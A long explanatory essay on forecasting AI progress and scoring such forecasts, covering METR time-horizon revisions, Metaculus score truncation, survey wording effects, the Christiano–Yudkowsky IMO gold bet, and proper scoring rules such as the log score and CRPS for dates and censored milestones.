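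The measure can also change before the deadline. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, its estimates for existing models changed, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. In March it corrected an analysis mistake that had affected its estimates. A downward correction of 4% would take the estimate for Mythos Preview below three hours, which could matter for any question about the figure as it stands at the end of the year rather than as first published.

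A bigger change came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations. The update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

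A panellist who answered "3.4 hours" in April was thinking of the old tasks, and the same model might have a longer or shorter horizon on the new ones. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses a rule from an AI Digest survey to handle this. The judge switches to a new set of tasks if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. A judge could reasonably doubt whether designing an evaluation is as difficult for an AI as debugging a program that takes a person equally long. Specifying the January 2026 set of tasks in the wording would be simpler, but the question would then depend on METR continuing to use that set. METR already considers measurements above 16 hours on it unreliable, so it would be a poor choice for a forecast such as Cotra's.

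### Yes at any time, No only at the deadline

Metaculus uses the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" A landing would resolve the question as Yes the same day, but nobody can resolve it as No until 2030. This asymmetry can make an otherwise proper score reward dishonest forecasts if people can update them and the platform averages the scores over time.

Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stands. In the site's example, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster joins on the second day at 40%, moves to 70% on the third and to 80% on the fifth. Her daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

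Suppose a question asks whether a milestone will happen within two periods. The milestone has a 20% chance of happening in the first period and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance in the second. The chance that it happens in neither period is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the true probability of Yes is 36%. An honest forecaster says 36% in the first period and, if nothing happens, 20% in the second.

Now suppose the platform averages her scores only over the periods in which the question was actually open.

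| When the milestone happens | Probability | Answer | Share of her score that comes from the first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 20% | Yes | All |
| Second period | 16% | Yes | Half |
| Never | 64% | No | Half |

If the answer is Yes, the first forecast often makes up her whole score. If it is No, the first forecast never counts for more than half. Its expected weight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.28 for Yes and 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 for No. Under the Brier score, a first forecast of q therefore adds

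0.28(1 − q)² + 0.32q²

to her expected score. This is lowest when

q = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.32) = 47%

The log score gives the same answer. She improves her expected Brier score from 0.220 to 0.213 by saying 47% instead of 36%, even though she knows 47% is wrong.

The distortion is larger when the deadline is further away relative to the time between updates. If a question is open for twelve months and the milestone has a 5% chance in each month, the true probability is 46%, but the best-scoring forecast in the first month is 75%. Forecasts start too high and then drop, so they are most misleading soon after a question opens.

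Fixing the weights in advance solves this. If each period always counts for half, the first forecast has an expected weight of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 for Yes and 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 for No. The best forecast is then 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%, which is the forecaster's actual belief.

Fixed weights require a score for the time after a question resolves. Metaculus uses zero from the resolution until the scheduled close, and calls this "score truncation". A different constant would also preserve the incentive to forecast honestly, because forecasters couldn't change it by misreporting. Zero makes sense for the Baseline score because a forecast of 50% scores zero. Under the Brier score, zero is perfect, so using it would make everyone's forecasts look better than they were on questions that resolve early. A better choice would be 0.25, the Brier score for a forecast of 50%.

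The drawback is that forecasters can get a surprisingly small reward for being right. Someone who says 80% throughout scores +68 if the milestone arrives at the end of the second period, but only +34 if it arrives at the end of the first. The earlier arrival also halves the loss for someone who says 20%. Metaculus compares this to treating each day as a separate question, so someone who correctly forecast an early Moon landing would have answered fewer questions before the outcome was known.

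A simpler option is to score one forecast per person, made at a set time. Metaculus offers a "spot" score that does this, and surveys usually collect only one answer. In the two-period example, a single forecast of 36% gets a Brier score of 0.41 if the milestone is reached in either period. But this method gives forecasters no credit for updating well. A skilled forecaster would lower the forecast from 36% to 20% if the first period passed without the milestone, and leaving it at 36% would raise the expected Brier score for the second period by 0.026.

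Even with fixed weights, early successes can distort a record before the deadline, as they do when failed papers take longer to appear. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* could easily have this problem. It has 18 thresholds, from more than 6 hours to more than 50, and its creator can resolve each one as soon as a model passes it. Halfway through the year, every resolved threshold would be a Yes. The remedy is to wait until the deadline and then count all the predictions together, including those that resolved early.

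### Asking for a probability or for a year

The difference that Zhang and colleagues found between two forms of the same question had already appeared in a 2016 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts (2017) reports that respondents who gave the probability of a milestone by a given year consistently forecast later arrival than those who gave the year for a given probability. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, showed the same pattern when they answered similar questions while the survey was being prepared.

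AI Impacts called this "modest evidence" and had not seen the bias elsewhere. It didn't know which version gave more reliable answers. The later result from Zhang and colleagues makes it less likely that the finding was due to chance.

By 2023, AI Impacts was using two versions of its timeline question as a precaution. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person got the same version throughout, to reduce confusion. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups' answers, but they can't tell whether any one person would have answered the two versions inconsistently.

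AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. The 2047 figure combines answers to two versions of the question, one asking for the probability of the milestone by given years and the other asking for the years in which given probabilities would be reached. In earlier surveys, people asked for probabilities gave later forecasts. If that was also true in 2023, asking everybody for probabilities would have produced a later year than 2047, even though researchers' beliefs were the same.

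A small difference in probability can become a large difference in years. Suppose someone thinks machine intelligence has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. That implies a 16% chance within 10 years and a 29% chance within 20. If she instead says 40% within 40 years, perhaps because 50% feels too bold, her median moves from year 40 to year 54.

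AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range rather than a single median year, such as 2048 to 2103 for the full automation of human work. How a milestone is defined can affect the forecast even more than the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Sarma and colleagues also list sensitivity to wording among the main limitations of expert surveys.

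The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% horizon contain a similar puzzle. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The last two columns of this table show the doubling times implied by each group's two medians, starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Doubling time until the end of 2026 | Doubling time after that |
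|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

Together, the experts' medians imply that progress will become more than five times slower after New Year. A few experts may believe that, or may expect METR to stop measuring. The two median answers can also come from different people. But it seems more likely that many panellists answered each question without checking whether their answers were consistent. The institute could test this by showing panellists the growth rate their answers imply and letting them revise.

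The wording of the question can also affect a comparison of scores. If milestones tend to arrive sooner than people expect, wording that leads to later forecasts will also lead to worse scores.

### What a fixed deadline gains and costs

The main advantage of a calendar date is that everyone knows when they will get an answer. A funder that has to decide in January which research to support can ask about 31 December, but it can't plan around "when lab L publishes its next paper". Twenty predictions with the same deadline can also all be scored on the same day, so no pending items distort the record. Predictions about cancelled releases still count, because a missing result means No in a by-date question and leaves the previous best score in place in a question about the best score. The main remaining reason to void a prediction is that its measure has disappeared or become unusable.

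Fixed dates also make it easier to compare forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask experts, superforecasters and the public the same question, and all their answers will eventually be scored against the same number. A fair comparison would still separate the answers given before 8 May, when METR published Mythos Preview's result, from those given after.

Predictions tied to a calendar date require forecasters to know about more than the research. An expert might correctly foresee how well the next models will do and still get a bad score because she doesn't know how long METR takes to publish. A single delay can also affect many predictions. If an evaluator closes over the Christmas holidays, ten predictions about ten different models could all resolve No for that reason. Those ten misses would be much weaker evidence about the forecaster than ten independent ones.

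Scoring against a single deadline also treats a near miss the same as a wide one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that METR will publish an 80% horizon of at least eight hours by 31 December, and METR does so on 4 January. Her Brier score is 0.81, the same as if no model had reached eight hours for another decade. A sceptic who said 20% because he thought AI progress had stalled gets a better score, 0.04. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, and these accidents of timing should roughly even out over many predictions with different deadlines. But few people have made enough predictions about AI for that to happen.

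Adding more deadlines can help distinguish a forecast that was wrong by days from one that was wrong by months. Suppose she also gives 95% for the end of March and 97% for the end of June. If METR publishes on 4 January, her average Brier score over the three deadlines is 0.27. If it publishes nothing by the end of June, her average is 0.88. The three scores are not independent evidence of her skill, since one result determines them all. A forecast that spreads probability over every possible date allows an even finer distinction between small and large timing errors.

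## Converting one kind into the other

An event-based prediction leaves open when the event will happen, so turning it into a date-based one requires a forecast of the timing. Let T be the deadline and X the result, such as beating a standard baseline. For the next interpretability paper from lab L,

P(out by T and shows X) = P(out by T) × P(shows X, given out by T)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the paper will appear by 31 December 2027, and a 50% chance that its method will beat the baseline if it appears by then. Her date-based forecast should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

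### What the combined number hides

Nobody can recover the two underlying probabilities from the 30% alone. Another forecaster might have reached it by giving the paper a 40% chance of appearing in time and the method a 75% chance of winning. The two forecasters would then have identical date-based forecasts despite disagreeing about how good L's method is.

The two forecasters will also get identical scores. If L publishes in November and its method loses, both get a Brier score of 0.09, even though the one who gave the method a 75% chance of winning was much further off about the research.

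As in the ARC-AGI-3 example, a No can have more than one cause. For the forecaster who said 60% and 50%, the 70% chance of a No combines a 40% chance that no paper appears in time and a 30% chance that a paper appears but its method loses. If the result is No, a missing paper is therefore the more likely cause (57%).

She can separate these causes by forecasting three outcomes instead of two and using the log score.

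| Situation at the deadline | Probability | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| L has published and its method won | 30% | −1.20 |
| L has published and its method lost | 30% | −1.20 |
| L has not published | 40% | −0.92 |

The score of −1.20 for a win is the sum of −0.51, for giving publication in time a 60% chance, and −0.69, for giving the method a 50% chance. A loss splits the same way, and if L publishes nothing, the score of −0.92 comes only from the timing forecast. Over many papers, a scorer can add up the timing scores and the research scores separately to see which kind of mistake a forecaster tends to make. The Brier score doesn't split like this. After a win, the 30% forecast scores 0.49, whereas the separate forecasts of 60% and 50% score 0.16 and 0.25, a total of 0.41.

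### Late papers and other groups

An event-based prediction also covers papers that miss the deadline, and these may succeed more or less often than papers that meet it. Suppose the forecaster gives L's paper a 60% chance of appearing by the deadline, a 30% chance of appearing in the following year, and a 10% chance of not appearing by the end of that year, which would void the event-based prediction. Her event-based forecast is the chance of a win in the 90% of cases where the paper appears by then.

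| Chance that a late paper's method wins | Event-based forecast | Date-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 30% |

The 20% success rate for late papers would make sense if authors take longer to write up disappointing results, and the 80% rate if L keeps improving a weak method until it wins. Multiplying the event-based forecast by the 60% chance of publication works only if late papers are as likely to succeed as prompt ones. Here it gives 24% in the top row and 36% in the bottom row, but the right answer in both is 30%.

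If anyone's paper counts, the forecast needs another term:

P(anyone shows X by T) = P(L's next paper shows X by T) + P(it doesn't, but another paper does by T)

"Another paper" includes a second one from L. Suppose the forecaster gives another paper a 10% chance of winning if L's next paper appears in time and loses, because that loss would be a bad sign for related methods, and a 30% chance if L publishes nothing in time. The extra term is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 15%, which brings the total to 45%. With the pessimistic view of late papers, the same beliefs give a 40% chance that L's next paper wins whenever it appears, a 30% chance that it wins by the deadline, and a 45% chance that anyone's paper wins by the deadline.

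### A bet with two wordings

In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They made a bet in which one worded his prediction in terms of an event and the other in terms of a date. Christiano set out both predictions the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits.

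Yudkowsky first gave a probability of at least 16% that someone would meet the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. He then noticed that its rules required the developers to release the AI as open source before the contest began. He thought an obstacle like that could make the prediction resolve No even if the technology was good enough, so he restated it as more than 16% on the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's summary still described both predictions as about an AI made before the contest.

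An AI that can win gold in July still has that ability in December, so the year-end claim is at least as likely as the contest claim. The date wording here allows five more months for an AI to gain the ability, whereas the deadline for L's paper narrowed the claim and lowered its probability.

Traders on the Manifold market about the bet noticed the mismatch. One argued that a new model could settle the question by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano commented that he would judge only on the 2025 contest. In a longer clarification there in 2025, he called the difference between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" the "largest point of confusion" and compared several readings of the bet.

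| Reading | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold | 8% |
| An AI can attempt the 2025 problems until the end of 2025 | About 10% |
| An AI can attempt any past Olympiad at any time | Much higher |

The increase from 8% to 10% implies that he saw about a 2% chance (2 points out of the remaining 92) that an AI would succeed by the end of the year if none was good enough by the contest. But he gave the 10% only in 2025, as a guess at what he would have said originally, so it is weaker evidence of his views at the time than the 8%.

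Christiano preferred the event wording partly because it was what he had been predicting, and Yudkowsky had never corrected Christiano's summary. Christiano also thought it was more precise and spared the judge from deciding whether a system had been fitted to problems that were already public. If Yudkowsky claimed victory over a success late in 2025, Christiano wouldn't love it but would consider it "not crazy", since they would have predicted different things.

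The event wording still needed a definition of "built". Christiano required that the software be written, the computers exist, and the settings be chosen before the contest. A company couldn't run a hundred full-length attempts and report the one that won gold, but a system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches. If the attempt came within a week of the contest and showed no clear sign of adjustments, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt. If nobody would say how long the system had run and it seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the limit of four and a half hours a day.

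A dispute on another market supports his worry about late attempts. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that at least some outsiders could use before the contest. Soon afterwards, a trader cited a paper as evidence that an existing model could win gold with the right prompts. The market's creator rejected the paper, saying the researchers had given the model hints. The creator argued that anyone who knows the solutions can steer a model towards them, and in the extreme case could paste all six solutions into the prompt. An independent evaluation had found no public model close to gold, and the market resolved No on 29 July.

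Yudkowsky's wording has the advantage of not depending on whether a company enters a contest or publishes its system. But Christiano's wording is better for a bet that somebody has to judge, because the Olympiad provides new problems, established marking standards and a cutoff score for gold, while Yudkowsky's "technical capability" comes with no test.

### The 2025 result and the settlement

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had won gold at the International Math Olympiad (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced its own gold-medal result two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

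According to the companies' statements, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* also reproduces, three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs and the contest's own coordinators marked Google's. Both companies said their systems had worked within the human contestants' time limits. Under Christiano's rule, the companies also got the benefit of the doubt about adjustments because the attempts came so soon after the contest. The result therefore met his stricter wording, and so also met Yudkowsky's broader wording.

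The market would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its creator confirmed on Manifold that it would resolve Yes even if they disagreed, although he would first wait for them to try to agree. The price was therefore an estimate of the probability that at least one of them would acknowledge success, which isn't quite what either had predicted. In what appears to be his reply on Manifold, Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled, and he hoped they would write it up.

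A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved Yes, "with Paul confirming". Before the results came out, Christiano had said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. The reported confirmation fits that standard, though the comment doesn't quote it.

People looking up the outcome could easily find the wrong market. Manifold had also opened a cash-prize version with the same title, then voided it as "N/A" in December 2024, more than seven months before the result. Manifold explained on the market's page that it had rushed the launch and that the criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes, so the "N/A" doesn't indicate who won the bet.

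The choice of source could matter even more than the choice between event and date. Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, was about whether any AI would win gold by 31 December, but it was to be resolved using the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate AI mathematics prize as sources. In the end, traders paid only 0.1 cents for a share that would be worth a dollar if the answer was Yes, presumably because they expected neither source to recognise the July results.

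### An easy set of problems

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would reveal something new. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) then argued that the gold medals were mostly the first kind, because of which problems happened to come up.

The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and rated problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal". A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in a US contest, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The five problems solved in 2025 were therefore easier than ones AI could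 already solve, and the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely fast progress. Epoch still saw progress in reliability, because the new models solved all five with a single submission each.

This is a good reason not to conclude much about progress in the months before July 2025. It is a weaker defence of a forecast from 2022, when the earlier successes were also still in the future. Easy problems also don't clearly make gold easier to win, because human contestants do better on them and the score needed for gold goes up. Christiano had been most worried about a year in which 28 points or fewer would be enough for gold, so that a system could win it with four complete solutions, but the AI systems in 2025 needed five.

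Before the result was known, Christiano gave some reasons why 8% might have been too low. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew, and that wanting to be consistent with his even lower first guess had kept his number down. He also said public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. His separate 4% forecast for an AI solving the contest's hardest problem did better in 2025, since neither system solved problem 6.

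### Scoring the bet in bits

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two between the probabilities they gave to what happened. The number of bits is the difference between their base-2 log scores. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the predictions as exactly 8% and 16%.

If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

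If no AI won gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit, to Christiano

The amounts are unequal because a gold medal would have surprised Christiano much more than its absence would have surprised Yudkowsky. Each man could still expect to gain under his own probability. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits.

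Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, or 67% against 33%. If the bet had resolved No, they would have given Christiano only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. One commenter thought doubling was far too strong and suggested factors of about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable for readers to change their minds very little, because the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man and was imperfect evidence about their wider views of AI.

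Yudkowsky originally said "at least 16%", which is too open-ended to score. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure beforehand if he wanted more credit. At 33%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits for the gold medals but lost almost half a bit if they hadn't come.

The one-bit credit also depends on both probabilities being for the same claim. If Yudkowsky's 16% was for the year-end version, the fair comparison is with Christiano's 10%, and the credit drops to log₂(0.16 / 0.10) = 0.68 bits. Scaling the 16% to the contest version in the same proportion gives 12.8%, which against Christiano's 8% again yields 0.68 bits. The difference in wording could account for about a third of the credit, even though both versions came true.

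### From one paper to a year of research

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, converted Stephen Casper's list of ten predictions when he created a Manifold market based on it. Three of his four changes affected each prediction's probability.

| | Casper's list | Mowshowitz's market | Effect on the chance of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work counts | Anthropic's | Anyone's | Raises it |
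| Time allowed | Until Anthropic's next paper | Until 26 May 2025, about a year | Raises it |
| Model studied | Anthropic's choice | Roughly as good as Claude Sonnet or better | Lowers it |
| Form of the forecast | Ten separate probabilities | One price for at least eight of ten | None |

The Manifold market's rules suggested that a model could be up to 20 points below Sonnet on Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. A 20-point gap means the weaker model wins about 47% of direct comparisons, so the requirement was strict. It could exclude successful experiments on the small models that many academic researchers use.

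The changes would have affected some items more than others. Casper gave 10% to training a model to behave well while something disturbs its features, partly because he didn't think Anthropic was working on it. He thought someone should try it and might do so himself, and the market would have counted his work. He gave 5% to finding and fixing a new kind of fault because he saw no reason why it should work, so letting more people try it for a year would raise that probability less. So no single multiplier could convert Casper's ten probabilities into probabilities for the market.

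Because the paper had already achieved the first three items, a Yes required five of the remaining seven. With Casper's original probabilities, and assuming the items were independent, the chance of that was about 0.06%. If the extra time and researchers had raised the probability of each of the seven to 50%, the chance of a Yes would still have been only 23%.

The market resolved No on 2 June 2025. That result is consistent with other researchers having achieved anywhere from none to four of the remaining seven items. Four would have meant a very different year for the field than none, and ten separate markets would have shown how many were achieved.

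The evidence was also harder to find. Casper could check his predictions by reading one paper, but a judge of the market would have had to search a year of everyone's research. In late May, Mowshowitz said he presumed that the milestone had not been reached and gave traders a short time to argue otherwise. This is a practical way to resolve a small market, but an obscure success counts only if somebody brings it up.

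### Writing both versions together

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by writing the event-based and date-based versions at the same time.

1. Write one set of criteria for the milestone and use it in both versions. List every remaining difference, such as whose work counts, and note whether it makes the claim easier or harder to satisfy.
2. Forecast the timing of the event, then the result if the event happens by the deadline, and then the result if it happens later.
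3. Calculate the combined probabilities, adding a term for other groups if their work counts. If one claim includes another, check that its probability is at least as high.
4. Choose a date after which the event-based version is void, and say how long people have to report a result. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* named the 2025 contest and allowed one month after it for reports.
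5. When the deadline comes, record what happened to the event as well as whether the answer was Yes or No.

For lab L, the result could be:

> There is a 40% chance that L's next interpretability paper will beat baseline B. This forecast is void if L has published no such paper by 31 December 2028. There is a 60% chance that L will publish that paper by 31 December 2027, and a 30% chance that L will publish it by then and it will beat B. There is a 45% chance that at least one paper, from L or anyone else, will have beaten B by 31 December 2027.

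The Brier scores at the end of 2027 would then depend on what L and the other groups had done.

| What has happened | L's next paper wins (40%) | L publishes in time (60%) | L's next paper wins in time (30%) | Anyone wins in time (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L published and won | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| L published and lost, and nobody else won | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| L published nothing, and nobody else won | Pending | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
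| L published nothing, and another group won | Pending | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

One paper can determine all four scores, so the forecaster should choose in advance which version counts toward her track record. She should use the others to find out whether she misjudged the research, L's schedule or the competition.

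## Scoring a predicted date or level

Each of the four predictions about lab L needs only one probability. If a forecaster instead spreads probability over all possible dates or test scores, the scorer needs a formula that compares the whole distribution with the actual date or score.

### The height of the curve and the distance from it

One way to judge a curve is by its height at the outcome. This height is a density, meaning probability per unit of whatever the forecast is about. If a forecaster spreads all her probability evenly over test scores from 70 to 80, the density is 10% per point in that range and zero elsewhere. With f as the density and y as the outcome,

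log score = ln f(y)

and higher is better.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole curve. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is x or lower. In a perfect forecast, F would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at the outcome. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between that jump and the actual forecast:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. At any x, the squared gap is the Brier score for the yes-or-no prediction "The outcome will be x or lower", so the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over every possible threshold. Because the Brier score is proper, the CRPS is too.

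Suppose four people forecast the best score on a test at the end of the year. Each spreads probability evenly over a range, and the best score turns out to be 75.

| Range of the forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 | −2.30 | 0.8 |
| 60 to 70 | Minus infinity | 8.3 |
| 20 to 30 | Minus infinity | 48.3 |
| 0 to 100 | −4.61 | 14.6 |

For the forecaster who said 60 to 70, F climbs from 0 to 1 over those ten points, which adds 3.3 to the CRPS. F then stays at 1 for the five points up to 75, where it should still be 0, which adds 5. The forecaster who said 20 to 30 also gets 3.3 for the climb, but F then stays at 1 for the 45 points up to 75, which adds 45. The log score ranks these two equally, and below the person who knew nothing and spread probability over the whole scale, because both gave 75 a density of zero. The CRPS ranks the forecaster who said 60 to 70 above that person.

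The log score's severity has some merit, because the forecaster who said 60 to 70 claimed that 75 was impossible. Anyone who had bet heavily on that claim would have lost a lot of money. But someone planning around the forecast would much rather be wrong by five points than by 45.

Real forecasts usually have tails, so the log score often favours the closer forecast too. If two people forecast with bell curves that have a standard deviation of 5, one centred on 70 and the other on 60, an outcome of 75 gives them log scores of −3.03 and −7.03. The closer forecaster scores better because her curve is higher at 75, and her score does not depend on where she put the rest of her probability.

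The CRPS has the same units as the forecast. If a forecaster puts all their probability on one value, the CRPS is the size of the error, so someone who was certain of 31 December gets a CRPS of four days if the result comes on 4 January. A scorer can also work out rough limits on the CRPS from a few published figures. In February 2025, ten people forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). Their combined curve had a median of 94.2% and put half its probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. The best performance turned out to be 80.9%. Those figures don't determine the density at 80.9%, but they limit the CRPS to between 6.5 and 12.5 points, and a smooth curve through them would score between 9 and 10. Putting all the probability on 88%, the median forecast in AI Digest's survey, would have scored 7.1.

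A weakness of the CRPS is that the choice of scale can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose METR measures a time horizon of 20 hours after one person predicted exactly 10 and another exactly 35. The first is closer in hours, with an error of 10 against 15, but the second is closer in doublings, with an error of 0.8 against 1. Changing the scale doesn't affect a comparison of log scores, because it adds the same amount to every forecaster's score. For a quantity that grows by doubling, a forecaster who plans to use the CRPS should say in advance that it will be calculated in doublings.

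Some graders instead use judgement to give credit for near misses. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades each of its forecasts as a hit, a partial or a miss after about a year. For ten forecasts made in 2025, it recorded two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if a partial counts for nothing, 45% if it counts for half and 70% if it counts in full. The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

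### Metaculus's limits on the curve

Metaculus uses the log score and avoids scores of minus infinity by adding a flat density of 0.01 to every curve. It also caps each curve's peak at a density of about 35. These limits make sense if the question's whole range counts as one unit, so that a flat forecast has a density of about 1. In the example above, the forecasters who said 60 to 70 and 20 to 30 would then both score about ln 0.01 = −4.61 on Metaculus's scale, where a flat forecast scores zero.

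For dates and levels, the Baseline score is roughly 50 times the log score and ranges from −230 to +183. The worst possible score on a yes-or-no question is −897, so a forecaster who is certain and wrong loses much less on "When will a model reach 90%?" than on "Will a model reach 90% by December?"

The upper limit on density matters if the range is much wider than the forecaster's uncertainty. With a range of ten years, a forecast at the maximum density of 35 spreads all its probability over about 15 weeks. Someone who knows the exact day of a launch therefore can't score better than someone who knows it only to within those 15 weeks. A question writer can reduce this problem by choosing a narrower range, but the outcome is then more likely to fall outside it.

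If the outcome falls outside a question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question had been "Will the value be above the upper bound?" or "Will it be below the lower bound?" The range of the SWE-bench question started at 64.6%, and the forecasters gave a probability of only 0.4% to any lower result. Their log score would have been ln 0.004 = −5.52 whether the best result was 64% or 20%.

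### Milestones that have not happened yet

When a question asks for a date, the most common outcome beyond the range is that the event has not happened yet. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. When a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers likewise know only that those patients survived at least that long.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of happening in 2026, a 30% chance in 2027 and a 50% chance later. If the milestone has not happened by the end of 2026, we can already score her forecast. She gave an 80% chance to it not happening in 2026, so her log score is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it had happened in 2026, her score would have been ln 0.2 = −1.61.

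A year later, the scorer replaces the −0.22 with ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the milestone came in 2027, or with ln 0.5 = −0.69 if it still hasn't come. With the log score, scoring each year separately gives the same total. Once 2026 had passed without the milestone, her forecast implied a 30/80 = 37.5% chance for 2027. If the milestone came that year, she adds ln 0.375 = −0.98 to the −0.22 from the first year, which gives −1.20.

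This example uses whole years. If the forecast is a smooth curve instead, the scorer uses the log of the density at the date a milestone happened, or the log of the probability left for later dates if it hasn't happened yet. Everyone's densities have to be in the same unit, since a density per day is 365 times smaller than the same density per year.

Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) stays open until the end of 2061 unless the milestone comes sooner. At one point, the forecasters' estimate was 7 January 2026. If that was their median, they gave about a 50% chance to dates before the new year. No model had reached 90% by the end of 2025, so the forecast could be scored then, without waiting for the milestone or the closing date. Its log score would have been about ln 0.5 = −0.69.

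Scoring only the milestones that have happened favours whoever predicted early dates. Suppose two people forecast ten milestones. The cautious one gives each milestone a 20% chance of happening in 2026, 30% in 2027 and 50% later, and the eager one gives each 60%, 30% and 10%. Two of the milestones happen in 2026 and three in 2027, exactly as the cautious forecaster expected.

| Date of scoring | Milestones included | Eager forecaster's mean log score | Cautious forecaster's mean log score |
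|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | The two that have happened | −0.51 | −1.61 |
| End of 2026 | All ten | −0.84 | −0.50 |
| End of 2027 | The five that have happened | −0.93 | −1.37 |
| End of 2027 | All ten | −1.61 | −1.03 |

Counting only the milestones already reached, instead of all of them, turns both of the eager forecaster's losses into wins. The cautious forecaster could also exploit this rule. If she knew that the scorer would count only milestones reached by the end of 2027, her best forecast would be 40% for 2026, 60% for 2027 and 0% for later years, which are her real probabilities given that a milestone is reached by then.

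The log score therefore remains proper under censoring if the scorer includes unreached milestones in this way, because "not by the end of 2026" is one more possible outcome to which the forecaster has given a probability.

The CRPS also still works, but only if the scorer adds up the gaps between the forecast and the truth to the same cut-off date for every milestone. A date forecast needs a cut-off anyway. Without one, if somebody gives a milestone a 10% chance of never happening and it then happens, the gap never falls below 10 percentage points, and the CRPS is infinite.

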